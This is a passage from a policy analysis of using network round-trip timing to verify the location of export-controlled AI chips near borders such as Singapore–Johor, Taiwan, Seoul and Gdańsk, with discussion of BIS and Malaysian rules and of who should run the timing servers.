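Timing is much better at showing that a chip is in neither city. This is the more useful result for US controls, because a chip smuggled from Taiwan, Japan or Singapore breaks the same rules whether it ends up in Hong Kong or Shenzhen. There is a market for such chips. Transformer cites a New York Times report that vendors at a Shenzhen market openly sell Nvidia's H100.

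The server should be near where the chip is registered. This table shows the RTT that would rule out Hong Kong and all of Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen. The last column gives Hats Network's average RTTs from Hong Kong in August 2026.

| Server | Distance to nearest part of Guangdong | RTT must be under (fibre) | RTT must be under (vacuum) | Average RTT from Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
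| Taipei | 470 km | 4.7 ms | 3.1 ms | 14.7 ms |
| Singapore | 2,200 km | 22 ms | 14.7 ms | 31.5 ms |
| Tokyo | 2,560 km | 25.6 ms | 17.1 ms | 44.9 ms |

With the usual path stretch and fixed delay, a chip 10 km from its server would respond in about 0.4 ms and pass easily in all three cities. The chip in Taipei would pass even if a signature added 2 ms and the regulator used the vacuum speed of light. The regulator can therefore use that speed without failing many honest owners, and no radio or satellite link would help a smuggler.

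On the connections Hats Network measured, a chip in Hong Kong would respond 9.5 to 19 ms too late to meet the fibre-speed limits. A better connection to Taipei couldn't close the gap, because the city is about 810 km from Hong Kong. A round trip takes 8.1 ms in straight fibre, and 5.4 ms even in a vacuum.

In practice, a regulator would want to rule out all of China, which is a stricter test because other provinces are closer to some of the servers than Guangdong is. Fujian, for example, is much closer to Taipei. A chip that passes this test needs no separate test for Hong Kong or Shenzhen.

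## Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore and Johor, the southernmost state on the Malaysian peninsula, are separated by a strait about a kilometre wide at its narrowest. They are about as close as Hong Kong and Shenzhen, but both are nearly 2,000 km from China. One server can show that a chip in either place is outside China, but showing which of the two it is in requires a server inside almost every data centre. Distinguishing Singapore from Johor is more legally useful than distinguishing Hong Kong from Shenzhen, because US export rules treat Singapore and Malaysia as separate destinations.

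### Ruling out China

The nearest part of China, the south coast of Hainan, is about 1,980 km from Jurong in western Singapore, 1,970 km from the data centres at Nusajaya in southern Johor, and 1,950 km from those at Sedenak, farther inland. A server in Jurong can therefore rule out China for any chip that answers within 19.8 ms at the fibre speed, or 13.2 ms at the vacuum speed. With the usual path stretch of 2 and fixed delay of 0.2 ms, the server's coverage radius is 980 km at the fibre speed and 650 km at the vacuum speed.

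The table applies the placement rule to chips in the region's main data-centre clusters. Batam is the Indonesian island south-east of Singapore. (All distances in this section come from a map, and the short ones could be off by a kilometre or two, depending on the building.)

| Chip's location | Distance from Jurong server | Predicted RTT | Distance bound (fibre) | Distance bound (vacuum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
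| Nusajaya, Johor | 14 km | 0.48 ms | 48 km | 72 km |
| Tai Seng, Singapore | 22 km | 0.64 ms | 64 km | 96 km |
| Loyang, Singapore | 31 km | 0.82 ms | 82 km | 123 km |
| Sedenak, Johor | 46 km | 1.12 ms | 112 km | 168 km |
| Nongsa, Batam | 48 km | 1.16 ms | 116 km | 174 km |
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 6.2 ms | 620 km | 930 km |

All of them pass easily. The prediction for Kuala Lumpur is probably too low, since Console Connect's *Singapore Data Centers & Latency* gives a September 2019 RTT of 8.64 ms from Singapore, which implies a path stretch of about 2.8. Even 8.64 ms gives a distance bound of only 864 km at the fibre speed and 1,296 km at the vacuum speed. A planner could check for improvements since 2019 in the median RTTs that Microsoft publishes for its cloud regions, which have included Malaysia West since June 2025.

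A regulator can use the vacuum speed here with almost no disadvantage to honest owners. It also leaves the chip time to sign its reply during the timed exchange: more than 12 ms in Nusajaya, and about 4.5 ms in Kuala Lumpur on the 2019 connection. Detours also matter little. If a message from Jurong to Nusajaya went through Kuala Lumpur, with a path stretch of 2 on both legs, the RTT would be about 12 ms and the chip would still pass.

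The clearance is smaller if the regulator counts China's artificial islands in the Spratly archipelago, the nearest of which is about 1,300 km from Singapore. The clusters in Singapore, Johor and Batam would still pass at either speed, but Kuala Lumpur would have almost no clearance at the vacuum speed. Myanmar, which is also under a US arms embargo, is only about 1,100 km from Singapore. Ruling out Myanmar for a chip in Kuala Lumpur at the vacuum speed would require a faster connection or a server in Kuala Lumpur.

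One server in Singapore doesn't cover all of Malaysia. Kota Kinabalu, in Malaysian Borneo, is about 1,450 km away. The distance bound for a chip there would be around 2,900 km, so Kota Kinabalu would need another server.

### Telling Singapore from Johor

If the regulator wants to know which country a chip is in, Johor becomes the territory to exclude for a chip registered in Singapore, and the server's clearance falls from 1,980 km to about 10 km. The next table gives the distance from a server in each cluster to the nearest land across the border. For Batam and Kuala Lumpur, the territory to exclude is Singapore.

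| Server | Nearest land to exclude | Clearance | RTT must be under (fibre) | RTT must be under (vacuum) | Coverage radius (fibre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurong | Southern Johor | 8 km | 0.08 ms | 0.05 ms | None |
| Tai Seng | Pasir Gudang, Johor | 11 km | 0.11 ms | 0.07 ms | None |
| Loyang | Pasir Gudang, Johor | 7 km | 0.07 ms | 0.05 ms | None |
| Nusajaya | Western Singapore | 8 km | 0.08 ms | 0.05 ms | None |
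| Sedenak | North-western Singapore | 35 km | 0.35 ms | 0.23 ms | 7.5 km |
| Nongsa | Changi, Singapore | 16 km | 0.16 ms | 0.11 ms | None |
| Kuala Lumpur | Tuas, Singapore | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms | 140 km |

With a fixed delay of 0.2 ms, no chip within 20 km of the border can pass, and that strip includes nearly all of Singapore. Sedenak is far enough inland for an ordinary server to work, but the server's coverage radius shrinks to less than 2 km if the calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum.

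Kuala Lumpur is much easier. A server there could cover the city and the data centres of Cyberjaya, some 25 km to the south, at either speed. The server has to be in or near Kuala Lumpur, because the circle around a server in Singapore always contains Singapore and so can't rule it out. Showing that a chip is in Malaysia also means ruling out Indonesia, and the Indonesian island of Rupat, off Sumatra, is only about 110 km from Kuala Lumpur. This lowers the limit to 1.1 ms at the fibre speed, which leaves Cyberjaya about 40 km to spare, and to 0.73 ms at the vacuum speed, which leaves it less than 10 km. In Singapore, all three clusters are closer to Johor than to Indonesia, so a test that rules out Johor also rules out Batam.

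As in Hong Kong, a stricter cutoff doesn't help, because a chip in Nusajaya, Malaysia, is closer to the Jurong server than a chip in Tai Seng, Singapore, is. A second server in Loyang would show that the Tai Seng chip is within about 40 km of it, but Johor Bahru, the capital of the Malaysian state of Johor, is inside both that circle and the one around the Jurong server.

### How the two sides connect

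Network operators already sell both sides of the border as one area. Zenlayer's *Fabric for AI* describes a Singapore metropolitan network of nine data centres, including Equinix's JH1 in Johor, and advertises latency under 1 ms. If that is a round-trip time, it limits the distance to 100 km, which is enough to include Singapore, Sedenak and Batam.

Public figures for these short routes are mostly advertisements of this kind, but leased fibre in other cities gives a good idea of what is possible. Equinix's *Fiber Connect* lists round-trip delays calculated from measurements of the fibre between its buildings. A 32 km link in Dublin takes 0.306 ms and a 20 km link in Munich takes 0.194 ms, so each kilometre of fibre adds about 0.01 ms, as physics predicts. At that rate, 28 km of fibre between Jurong and Nusajaya would take 0.28 ms, before counting the equipment at either end. (A few entries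 can't be right as they stand. A 54 km link in Washington supposedly takes 0.264 ms, which would require a signal faster than light in a vacuum. It may be a one-way time.)

Whether Johor's data centres exchange traffic with one another locally or through Singapore matters a great deal for a server in Johor. Singapore may carry a large share of this traffic. W.Media's *Johor's 'connectivity deficit' will hamper growth* (2026) reports that speakers at a June 2026 conference said Johor needed more varied links between its data centres, more long-distance fibre across Malaysia and more landing stations for undersea cables. An executive from Global Telecom said that a new undersea cable could take six to seven years to get permission and land. A shortage of international cables suggests that much of Johor's foreign traffic leaves through Singapore, but it is weaker evidence about traffic between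 Johor's own data centres. A planner would need to trace the routes between those data centres carrier by carrier.

If a timing server and a nearby data centre in the Sedenak park exchanged traffic in Jurong, the detour would raise the distance bound to at least 92 km. That is well over Sedenak's clearance of 35 km, so every chip in the park would fail the test despite being close to the server. A direct cable inside the park would solve this.

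### When the border matters in law

Until November 2026, the destination alone did not trigger a licence requirement for advanced chips shipped from the United States to Singapore or Malaysia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer such chips to or within Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller or shipper meets reporting requirements.

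The rule treats Singapore and Malaysia identically, but sending a chip from one foreign country to another is still a reexport, even if its owner and use stay the same. Moving it within one country isn't a transfer if neither changes. An owner could therefore move chips across Singapore without a new licence, unless the existing licence named a site, but would need a new licence to move them a shorter distance into Johor.

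On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin needed a permit (*Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* describes a slightly looser procedure, in which the exporter sends the ministry a form at least 30 days in advance and the ministry then decides whether the shipment needs a permit. The form asks for the end user's address, the city and country of final destination, and any reexport authorisation from the chip's country of origin. The rule also covers Malaysia's free-trade zones.

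A company that knowingly breaks the rule can be fined up to 20 million ringgit, and an individual can be fined up to 10 million ringgit, imprisoned for up to ten years, or both. The maximum penalties for an unintentional breach are half as large. In a July 2026 notice to the World Trade Organization, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), Malaysia listed the rule as still in force.

The Malaysian rule applies to chips that leave or pass through the country, and not to those that arrive and stay. Combined with the American one, it makes the direction of a move matter:

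| Move, with the same owner and use | BIS | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Jurong to Loyang | No new licence, unless the existing one limits the site | Nothing |
| Jurong to Nusajaya | Reexport licence, or a report if the company is American | Nothing |
| Nusajaya to Jurong | Reexport licence, or a report if the company is American | 30 days' notice, and possibly a permit |
| Nusajaya to Sedenak | No new licence, unless the existing one limits the site | Nothing |

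None of these moves would show up in a test that only rules out China.

Both governments have a stake in knowing which side of the border a chip is on. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the export-control system. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, as quoted in Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). Malaysia puts the duty to comply with US chip rules on the data centres, according to the headline of CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). If a chip licensed for Singapore disappeared after being in Johor, a record of where it had been could determine which country was blamed.

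The remote-access part of the BIS rule concerns who uses a chip rather than where it is. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS had held since 2009 that cloud computing fell outside its export rules. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Johor that it could not have bought and shipped home. Under the new rule, the exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, in any country, will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. It does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

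Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 15,832 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

For this purpose, BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share work over a network as one system. An operator with 400 H100s in Jurong and 400 in Nusajaya, all serving one Chinese customer, would exceed the threshold if the sites were linked, though neither site would alone. Timing can't detect this, because every chip could pass both the China test and the Singapore–Johor test while a company in Beijing used all of them.

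### A layout for each question

For ruling out China, one server is enough if it works and its operator is honest. Three would tolerate one dishonest operator, and these sites would suit them:

1. Equinix SG5, in Jurong. PeeringDB's *Equinix SG5* lists four internet exchanges in the building, the largest of which connects 463 networks, so the server could probably reach most chip owners' carriers without long detours.
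2. Global Switch Tai Seng, on the other side of Singapore. It is one of the two core sites in Zenlayer's network, and Epsilon, another network operator, also sells dedicated optical connections there.
3. A carrier-neutral data centre in Kuala Lumpur, which is about 1,870 km from Hainan. It would keep working if a fault took down both servers in Singapore, and it would give local chips more time to sign.

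Each of the three sites can cover every cluster in the first table, even at the vacuum speed and with the 2019 path stretch of 2.8. DC Tuas could replace either Singapore site. JTC, the agency that develops Singapore's industrial estates, describes it as carrier-neutral and as the country's only data centre of its kind built together with a cable landing station. Johor would work as a fourth site but is less attractive than Kuala Lumpur because a break in its links to Singapore could isolate it.

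The Kuala Lumpur server can also show that chips in that city are not in Singapore. The servers in Singapore can't help with this test, so the regulator would need two more around Kuala Lumpur to tolerate one dishonest operator for it as well.

Telling Singapore from Johor requires the same arrangement as in Hong Kong, with a server in each data centre and a very quick reply. A fixed delay of 0.05 ms was short enough in Hong Kong but is marginal here. If signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a chip right beside the server passes by 500 metres in Jurong and Nusajaya but fails by 500 metres in Loyang. A planner should aim for a delay of about 0.02 ms, which gives a distance bound of 3 km.

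Neighbouring data centres mostly couldn't share a server. Baxtel's *Nxera*, a directory entry for a data centre in Johor, lists five existing or planned sites between 2.59 and 2.96 miles away (4.2 to 4.8 km), including three run by AirTrunk. With a fixed delay of 0.02 ms and a path stretch of 2, the distance bound for the nearest site would be over 10 km at the fibre speed, more than the clearance of about 8 km. Those six sites would probably need six servers, and the nine on Zenlayer's list up to nine more. In Sedenak, one server with the same fixed delay could cover everything within about 10 km at the vacuum speed if direct cables connected the buildings. Batam would need one server for each site or group of adjacent buildings.

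That is a lot of equipment for a border that many chips will never cross. If the aim is to enforce licences that name a country or a site, the three regional servers can at least alert inspectors to suspicious changes. Suppose a chip 2 km from the Jurong server normally has an RTT of 0.24 ms. After a move to Nusajaya, light needs 0.14 ms for the 28 km round trip, so with the same fixed delay of 0.2 ms the RTT can't fall below 0.34 ms. If the chip goes offline for a day and its shortest RTT is then 0.1 ms higher and stays there, an inspector has a reason to visit. A new route or a firmware update could cause the same rise, and an owner who planned ahead could hide the move by delaying the chip's replies from the start.

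## Other borders within a few hundred kilometres

Hong Kong is less than 30 km from mainland China and Singapore is nearly 2,000 km away. Many other places with data centres lie between those extremes. This section covers five: Gdańsk, near the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad; Seoul, near North Korea; Taiwan, across a strait from the Chinese province of Fujian; Abu Dhabi and Dubai, across the Gulf from Iran; and Hanoi, south of the Chinese region of Guangxi.

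### Which territories are restricted

BIS puts countries that raise particular concerns in group D, which has five subgroups: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and arms embargoes (D:5). *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a BIS rule from July, explains that BIS was enforcing its licence requirement for the most advanced chips in D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. The November rule restored the requirement for the same three subgroups, according to Morrison Foerster.

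All four neighbours are restricted. BIS lists Russia and North Korea in all five D subgroups, and China and Iran in four. Three of the five subgroups trigger the licence requirement, so a country in four subgroups must be in at least two of those three. None of the four countries is in group A.

Licence rules differ for the cities on the other side. Chips sent to Poland, South Korea or Taiwan need no licence on the basis of destination alone. The July rule moved the UAE into Country Group A:5 but kept the licence requirement for everyone except the UAE government and a list of approved companies. Vietnam is itself a restricted destination. *Việt Nam muốn Mỹ chấm dứt điều tra Mục 301* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam, reports that Vietnam asked in June to leave Country Groups D:1 and D:3.

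A chip in Hanoi can therefore pass the test for China and still be there illegally. To catch chips smuggled into Vietnam, a regulator would also have to rule out Vietnam when testing chips registered elsewhere. For a server in Singapore, that would cut the clearance from 1,980 km to about 800 km, which is still plenty for Singapore and Johor.

### The numbers

The table applies the placement rule with the usual path stretch of 2 and fixed delay of 0.2 ms. The UAE has two rows because Abu Dhabi and Dubai are about 120 km apart. The distances come from a map and could be off by several kilometres, an error that would matter most in Seoul.

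| City | Nearest prohibited territory | Clearance | RTT must be under (fibre) | RTT must be under (vacuum) | Coverage radius (fibre) | Coverage radius (vacuum) | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei | Islands off Pingtan, Fujian | 170 km | 1.7 ms | 1.13 ms | 75 km | 47 km | 1 |
| Abu Dhabi | Sirri Island, Iran | 160 km | 1.6 ms | 1.07 ms | 70 km | 43 km | 1 |
| Hanoi | Guangxi, near Lạng Sơn | 135 km | 1.35 ms | 0.9 ms | 57.5 km | 35 km | 1 |
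| Dubai | Abu Musa, held by Iran | 75 km | 0.75 ms | 0.5 ms | 27.5 km | 15 km | 1 or 2 |
| Gdańsk | Russian end of the Vistula Spit | 65 km | 0.65 ms | 0.43 ms | 22.5 km | 12 km | 1 or 2 |
| Seoul (Gasan district) | North Korean side of the Han estuary | 40 km | 0.4 ms | 0.27 ms | 10 km | 3 km | One in or beside each data centre |

The last column makes no allowance for dishonest operators.

Gdańsk is closer to Russian territory than the 100 km that IAPS gives as its distance from Kaliningrad. IAPS was referring to population centres, and the city of Kaliningrad is about 125 km away. But the border is much closer, on the Vistula Spit, a strip of sand that runs along the coast from Poland into Russia. A planner therefore has to measure the distance to the border rather than to the nearest city across it.

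All of these results depend on a chip that replies very quickly. For a chip right next to its server, the vacuum-speed limit leaves 0.93 ms for signing in Taipei, 0.87 ms in Abu Dhabi, 0.7 ms in Hanoi, 0.3 ms in Dubai, 0.23 ms in Gdańsk and 0.07 ms in Seoul. A chip that took a millisecond to sign inside the timed exchange would fail in all six cities. Under the fibre-speed limit, such a chip could still pass within 25 km of the server in Taipei, 20 km in Abu Dhabi and 7.5 km in Hanoi. Keeping the signature out of the timed exchange is therefore worthwhile in these cities as well as in Hong Kong and Johor.

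Detours are the other main risk to honest owners. Suppose the chip and the server are side by side, but their carriers exchange traffic d km away. Each message then covers d km out and d km back, so at the fibre speed the distance bound is 2fd + 100t, where f is the path stretch and t the fixed delay. The chip passes only if

d < (b − 100t) / (2f)

where b is the clearance. This is exactly half the coverage radius, and the same is true at the vacuum speed. The carriers must therefore meet within about 37 km of the server in Taipei at the fibre speed, but within 11 km in Gdańsk and 5 km in Gasan.

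### Cities where one server is enough

**Taipei.** A server in Taipei also covers Taoyuan at either speed, and at the fibre speed it covers Hsinchu, about 65 km away. Two more servers, in Taichung and Tainan, would cover the other large cities on Taiwan's west coast. At the vacuum speed, Hsinchu needs its own server, for a total of four.

The vacuum speed of light is the right choice for Taiwan because radio links across the strait are practical. After both cables from Taiwan to its Matsu islands broke in February 2023, the carrier Chunghwa Telecom used a microwave link from Yangmingshan, a mountain beside Taipei. Matsu is just off the coast of Fujian, at least 170 km from that mountain. If a test assumed the fibre speed, a chip with a straight radio link and the usual fixed delay could pass from as far as 225 km away, and part of the Fujian coast is within that distance.

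Taiwan's main island is far enough from mainland China that a handful of servers can tell which side a chip is on, and adding more would mostly protect against faults and dishonest operators. The unsigned proposal that builds on the IAPS report groups Taiwan with South Korea as needing dense coverage, but the two pose very different timing problems.

**Abu Dhabi.** The Iranian mainland is about 230 km from Abu Dhabi, but Sirri, an Iranian island with an oil terminal, is only 160 km away. One server still covers the city and its surroundings. The main thing to check is whether local traffic passes through Dubai. If messages between a chip and a server in Abu Dhabi took that route, each would travel at least 240 km, and the chip would fail.

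Submarine cables link the UAE with Iran, including one between Fujairah, on the UAE's east coast, and the Iranian port of Jask. A message from Jask to Dubai via Fujairah travels at least 260 km, so the RTT can't be less than 2.6 ms. That is far above the limit for Dubai, but it could fall below a cutoff based on the region's old detours through Europe or Asia.

**Hanoi.** The Hoa Lac technology park, where several Vietnamese carriers have data centres, is about 33 km west of central Hanoi. At the vacuum speed, a server in the city centre would only just cover the park. If most of the chips were in the park, a server there would be the better choice because it would be farther from China.

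Vietnam's carriers also have land cables to China through Lạng Sơn, so the shortest route from Guangxi to Hanoi doesn't depend on the undersea cables that carry much of the country's other traffic. With a path stretch of 2 and a fixed delay of 0.2 ms, a chip just across the border would answer a server in Hanoi in 2.9 ms. That is about twice the fibre-speed limit, but still short enough to look domestic to someone who had seen only the delays between Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, about 1,140 km to the south.

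**Dubai.** Iran and the UAE both claim Abu Musa, but the island counts as Iranian here because Iran controls it and could install a chip there. It is about 75 km from central Dubai and 90 km from the data centres in the south of the city. A server in the south would therefore have a fibre-speed radius of 35 km, enough to reach the centre. At the vacuum speed its radius is only 20 km, so the planner should probably add a second server in the centre.

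Leaving out Abu Musa, as a regulator might leave out Dangan Island near Hong Kong, would increase the clearance by only 30 km. The Iranian mainland is 150 km from Dubai, but Sirri is only about 105 km from the city centre. Since one or two servers are enough anyway, there is little reason to make the exception.

**Gdańsk.** IAPS gives the example of a Russian company that installs a chip in Kaliningrad and makes it appear to be in Gdańsk. A server in Gdańsk would detect this because the RTT from the city of Kaliningrad is at least 1.25 ms through straight fibre and 0.83 ms by radio, both above the fibre-speed limit of 0.65 ms.

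The Russian port of Baltiysk is more difficult. It is about 90 km from Gdańsk, mostly across open water, and a radio signal could make the round trip in 0.6 ms. A chip in Baltiysk would pass the fibre-speed test if the equipment added less than 0.05 ms, but it would fail the vacuum-speed test, which has a limit of 0.43 ms. Using the vacuum speed has little drawback here, since one server still covers Gdańsk, although Gdynia, about 20 km up the coast, would need another.

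Ordinary traffic is misleading at this border too. Kaliningrad has no land border with the rest of Russia, and in 2021 Rostelecom, the country's largest fixed-line carrier, finished a submarine cable linking it to the coast near St Petersburg. If a message from Kaliningrad reached Gdańsk through St Petersburg, the RTT would be about 18 ms. But Kaliningrad borders Poland, so a short private cable across the border would remove nearly all of that delay.

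Replies from honest chips in Gdańsk could be slow for a similar reason. If the chip owners' carriers exchanged traffic with a Gdańsk server's carrier only in Warsaw, 285 km away, the distance bound would be at least 570 km. The server therefore needs a direct connection to the chip owners' carriers.

Warsaw is an easier place to test chips. Belarus, which is in all five D subgroups, limits coverage there because its border is about 150 km away, while Russia's Kaliningrad border is about 230 km away. One server in Warsaw has a coverage radius of 65 km at the fibre speed and 40 km at the vacuum speed.

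### Seoul

Seoul's data centres are spread across the city and its southern suburbs, so their distances from North Korea vary a lot. Sangam, in the north-west, is about 30 km away, Gasan 40 km, Gangnam 45 km and Pangyo, a technology district south of the city, 60 km.

In theory, three ordinary servers could cover all four districts at the fibre speed. Pangyo is far enough from the border for its server to also cover Gangnam, 14 km away, while Sangam and Gasan would each need their own. At the vacuum speed, every district needs its own server, and even that isn't enough in Sangam, where a fixed delay of 0.2 ms uses up the entire 30 km of clearance.

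In practice, the routes rule out this layout. Even at the fibre speed, carriers would have to exchange traffic within 2.5 km of a server in Sangam and within 5 km of one in Gasan. An exchange in Gangnam would be too far from either. The reliable solution is a server in or beside each data centre, with a direct cable to the chips. Chips in Sangam would also need the quick reply, with the signature outside the timed exchange.

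Dense coverage alone wouldn't solve the problem, because extra servers can't narrow the strip where the fixed delay makes every chip fail.

### Whether to leave out North Korea

If the regulator ignores North Korea and rules out only China, the nearest territory that matters for Seoul is the tip of the Shandong peninsula, about 370 km from Gasan. The RTT limit rises to 3.7 ms at the fibre speed and 2.47 ms at the vacuum speed, and the coverage radius rises to 175 km and 113 km respectively. A single server could then cover the whole Seoul area, even if the signature takes one millisecond.

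In its Tokyo and Osaka example, IAPS made this kind of exception because it thought a chip in North Korea was "extremely unlikely" to reach Osaka in under 5 ms. It also expected a reply from North Korea to have a suspicious internet address or route.

This is a judgement about North Korea's network, not a physical limit. IAPS counts time in one direction, so its 5 ms is an RTT of 10 ms. North Korea's south-eastern coast is about 770 km from Osaka, and a straight fibre between them could give an RTT of 7.7 ms. Even a straight fibre to Pyongyang, about 990 km away, could give 9.9 ms. The example's RTT of 9.33 ms rules out Pyongyang but not the coast at the fibre speed, and rules out neither at the vacuum speed.

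It is a good judgement for ordinary smuggling. North Korea's known internet connections go through China and Russia. A message from Pyongyang to Seoul by way of Beijing would travel at least 1,760 km, so the RTT would be at least 17.6 ms, nearly five times the fibre-speed limit for ruling out China. A satellite wouldn't help much either, because even one only 350 km up adds at least 700 km to the path in each direction, or 4.7 ms to the round trip.

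A direct cable or radio link across the border would be fast enough, and a government could plausibly set up either. In 2005 the two Koreas connected a fibre-optic line across the border, which carried video calls between separated families. A radio link would need to cover only about 40 km. The operators would also need a relay in South Korea to pass messages to the server. The connection would then appear to come from a South Korean address, and a traced route might show nothing beyond the relay, so the warning signs that IAPS mentions could disappear. The signature would still be genuine because the real chip would produce it.

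South Korea watches this border closely, and somebody would have to keep the link hidden for as long as the checks continued. A reseller trying to profit from a few hundred chips is unlikely to attempt that, but the North Korean state might if it valued the chips enough.

A regulator could reasonably leave out a poorly connected territory if no working link crosses the border, replies over the known routes would miss the limit by a wide margin, and someone reviews the decision whenever a new cable opens. North Korea probably meets the first two conditions. Kaliningrad and Iran don't, because both have ordinary commercial networks, and Iran has direct cables to the UAE.

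The record should also separate what the timing showed from what was inferred from the state of the network. If a chip in Seoul answers within 2.47 ms, the timing rules out China, but only the state of the network makes North Korea implausible. If the record said only that the chip had passed, an investigator might later mistake an assumption about cables for a measurement.

### What timing can't settle

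The method could work in all six cities in the table, but it can't realistically work in some smaller places on the same borders. Kinmen, a group of islands that Taiwan governs, lies beside the Chinese city of Xiamen. Its main town is about 10 km from Chinese territory, so a chip there could pass only with an on-site server and a fixed delay of about 0.05 ms. Parts of the north coast are 2 or 3 km from Chinese islets, and even a delay of 0.02 ms adds 3 km to the distance bound at the vacuum speed of light. South Korean sites right beside the border have the same problem.

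In the UAE, the harder question is who has the chips. Under the Federal Register rule, an approved company in Abu Dhabi can receive advanced chips without a licence, while an unapproved company next door can't. If the chips moved from one to the other, every RTT could stay the same. A recipient's status can also change without its chips moving. Two of the approved companies, both based in the UAE, must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval.

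For sites close to a border, O'Gara and colleagues suggest authenticated satellite signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system, which are harder to fake than ordinary GPS. The owner would have to install an antenna, and might need a secure clock near the chip to detect recorded signals. That clock would have to be very accurate on Kinmen, because a signal relayed by radio from an antenna there to a chip 10 km away would arrive only about 0.03 ms late.

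Inspections are the more direct remedy, and inspectors can also check who is using the chips. Avellar and Grunewald consider inspections effective but costly, and would keep them for high-risk exports. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to stage. The Chip Security Act would allow periodic on-site audits as one way to comply, but Rehman points out that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, so that owners can't rearrange the evidence. BIS already has an export control officer in the UAE who could follow up suspicious results. Kinmen and the South Korean border sites probably hold few controlled chips, so visiting them may be cheaper than building special timing equipment.

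## Who should own and run the servers

Near a border, the best place for a landmark server is beside the chips. In Tsuen Wan and Jurong, a server anywhere else is too far away to rule out that the chips are across the border. But the building usually belongs to the chip owner or the owner's landlord, and whoever controls a server can make it report a false position or a false RTT. Compromised servers can shift the estimated location by hundreds of kilometres.

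This conflict is easier to avoid far from a border. One server in Singapore can show that chips in Kuala Lumpur are not in China, so the regulator can put it in a building that has no connection to the chip owner. The right operator therefore depends partly on how close the border is.

### What makes a server trustworthy

A regulator has to believe two things about a server: where it is and how long the reply took.

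A surveyor can find the server's position with a satellite receiver on the roof, where the signal is good, and measure from there to the rack. An error of a few metres doesn't matter. But if the server is 5 km closer to the border than the record shows, its clearance is 5 km smaller than the regulator thinks, and 5 km is more than half the clearance in Jurong.

Ordinary clock error is rarely a problem, because the server times each round trip with a single clock, which needn't agree with any other. A cheap quartz clock might run fast or slow by 50 parts per million. Over an RTT of 1 ms that is 50 nanoseconds, which changes the distance bound by 5 metres. The bigger risk is that somebody alters the software that reads the clock.

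Several protections work together:

- A locked rack keeps the building's staff away from the server, and an entry log shows who has opened it.
- A sealed case erases the server's signing key if anyone opens it, so a server that someone has opened can no longer produce valid records.
- The server signs each measurement, including the challenge, the reply and the RTT. Anyone who edits the record later breaks the signature.
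- Other landmark servers time it regularly and raise an alarm if the RTTs change.

None of these measures is enough alone. A signature shows which server made a record, but not that the server was still in its surveyed position. The case could also erase the key when it senses movement or loses power for more than an hour, but a technician would then have to visit after every long power cut. Other servers can detect a move to a distant city, but not a short move across a nearby border, for the same reason that they can't show which side of the border the chips are on. For an on-site server, the seal and inspectors' visits matter most.

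Nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades. Avellar and Grunewald describe cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) installs in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material when no inspector is there. The cameras are in plants that belong to the parties under inspection, which makes the precedent encouraging. But the agency's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Landmark servers have the same limitation, since they time only the chips that somebody has registered and connected.

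Adding operators helps less when the servers are on the chip owner's site than when they are elsewhere. If all three servers are in the owner's server room, one intruder might reach them all.

### Five possible operators

A server operator needs only a chip's public key and the certificates that tie that key to the manufacturer. The matching private key never leaves the chip. However, the chip can't respond to a landmark server without suitable firmware, which only the chipmaker can supply.

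Avellar and Grunewald propose that **chipmakers** such as Nvidia and AMD provide both the firmware and the servers. They argue that BIS lacks the money and staff to do most verification itself, and that the cost would be low compared with the chipmakers' profits. A chipmaker can also refuse to supply customers who won't cooperate.

**BIS** has the clearest interest in finding diverted chips and is the only candidate that can impose penalties, but its capacity is limited. The Congressional Budget Office's official cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), puts the added work at ten BIS employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate includes nothing for running servers, and a landmark network would cost $12.5 million a year at the top of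 the range given earlier. Foreign governments might also be reluctant to let a US enforcement agency keep machines in their data centres.

**Accredited auditors** would be independent companies that BIS approves, much as financial regulators approve accountants. They could provide staff that BIS lacks, but Avellar and Grunewald note that no accreditation system exists yet. Auditors would also be less independent if chip owners chose and paid them, because a strict auditor would lose customers. Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. They found that auditors reported more truthfully and factories polluted less when the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings.

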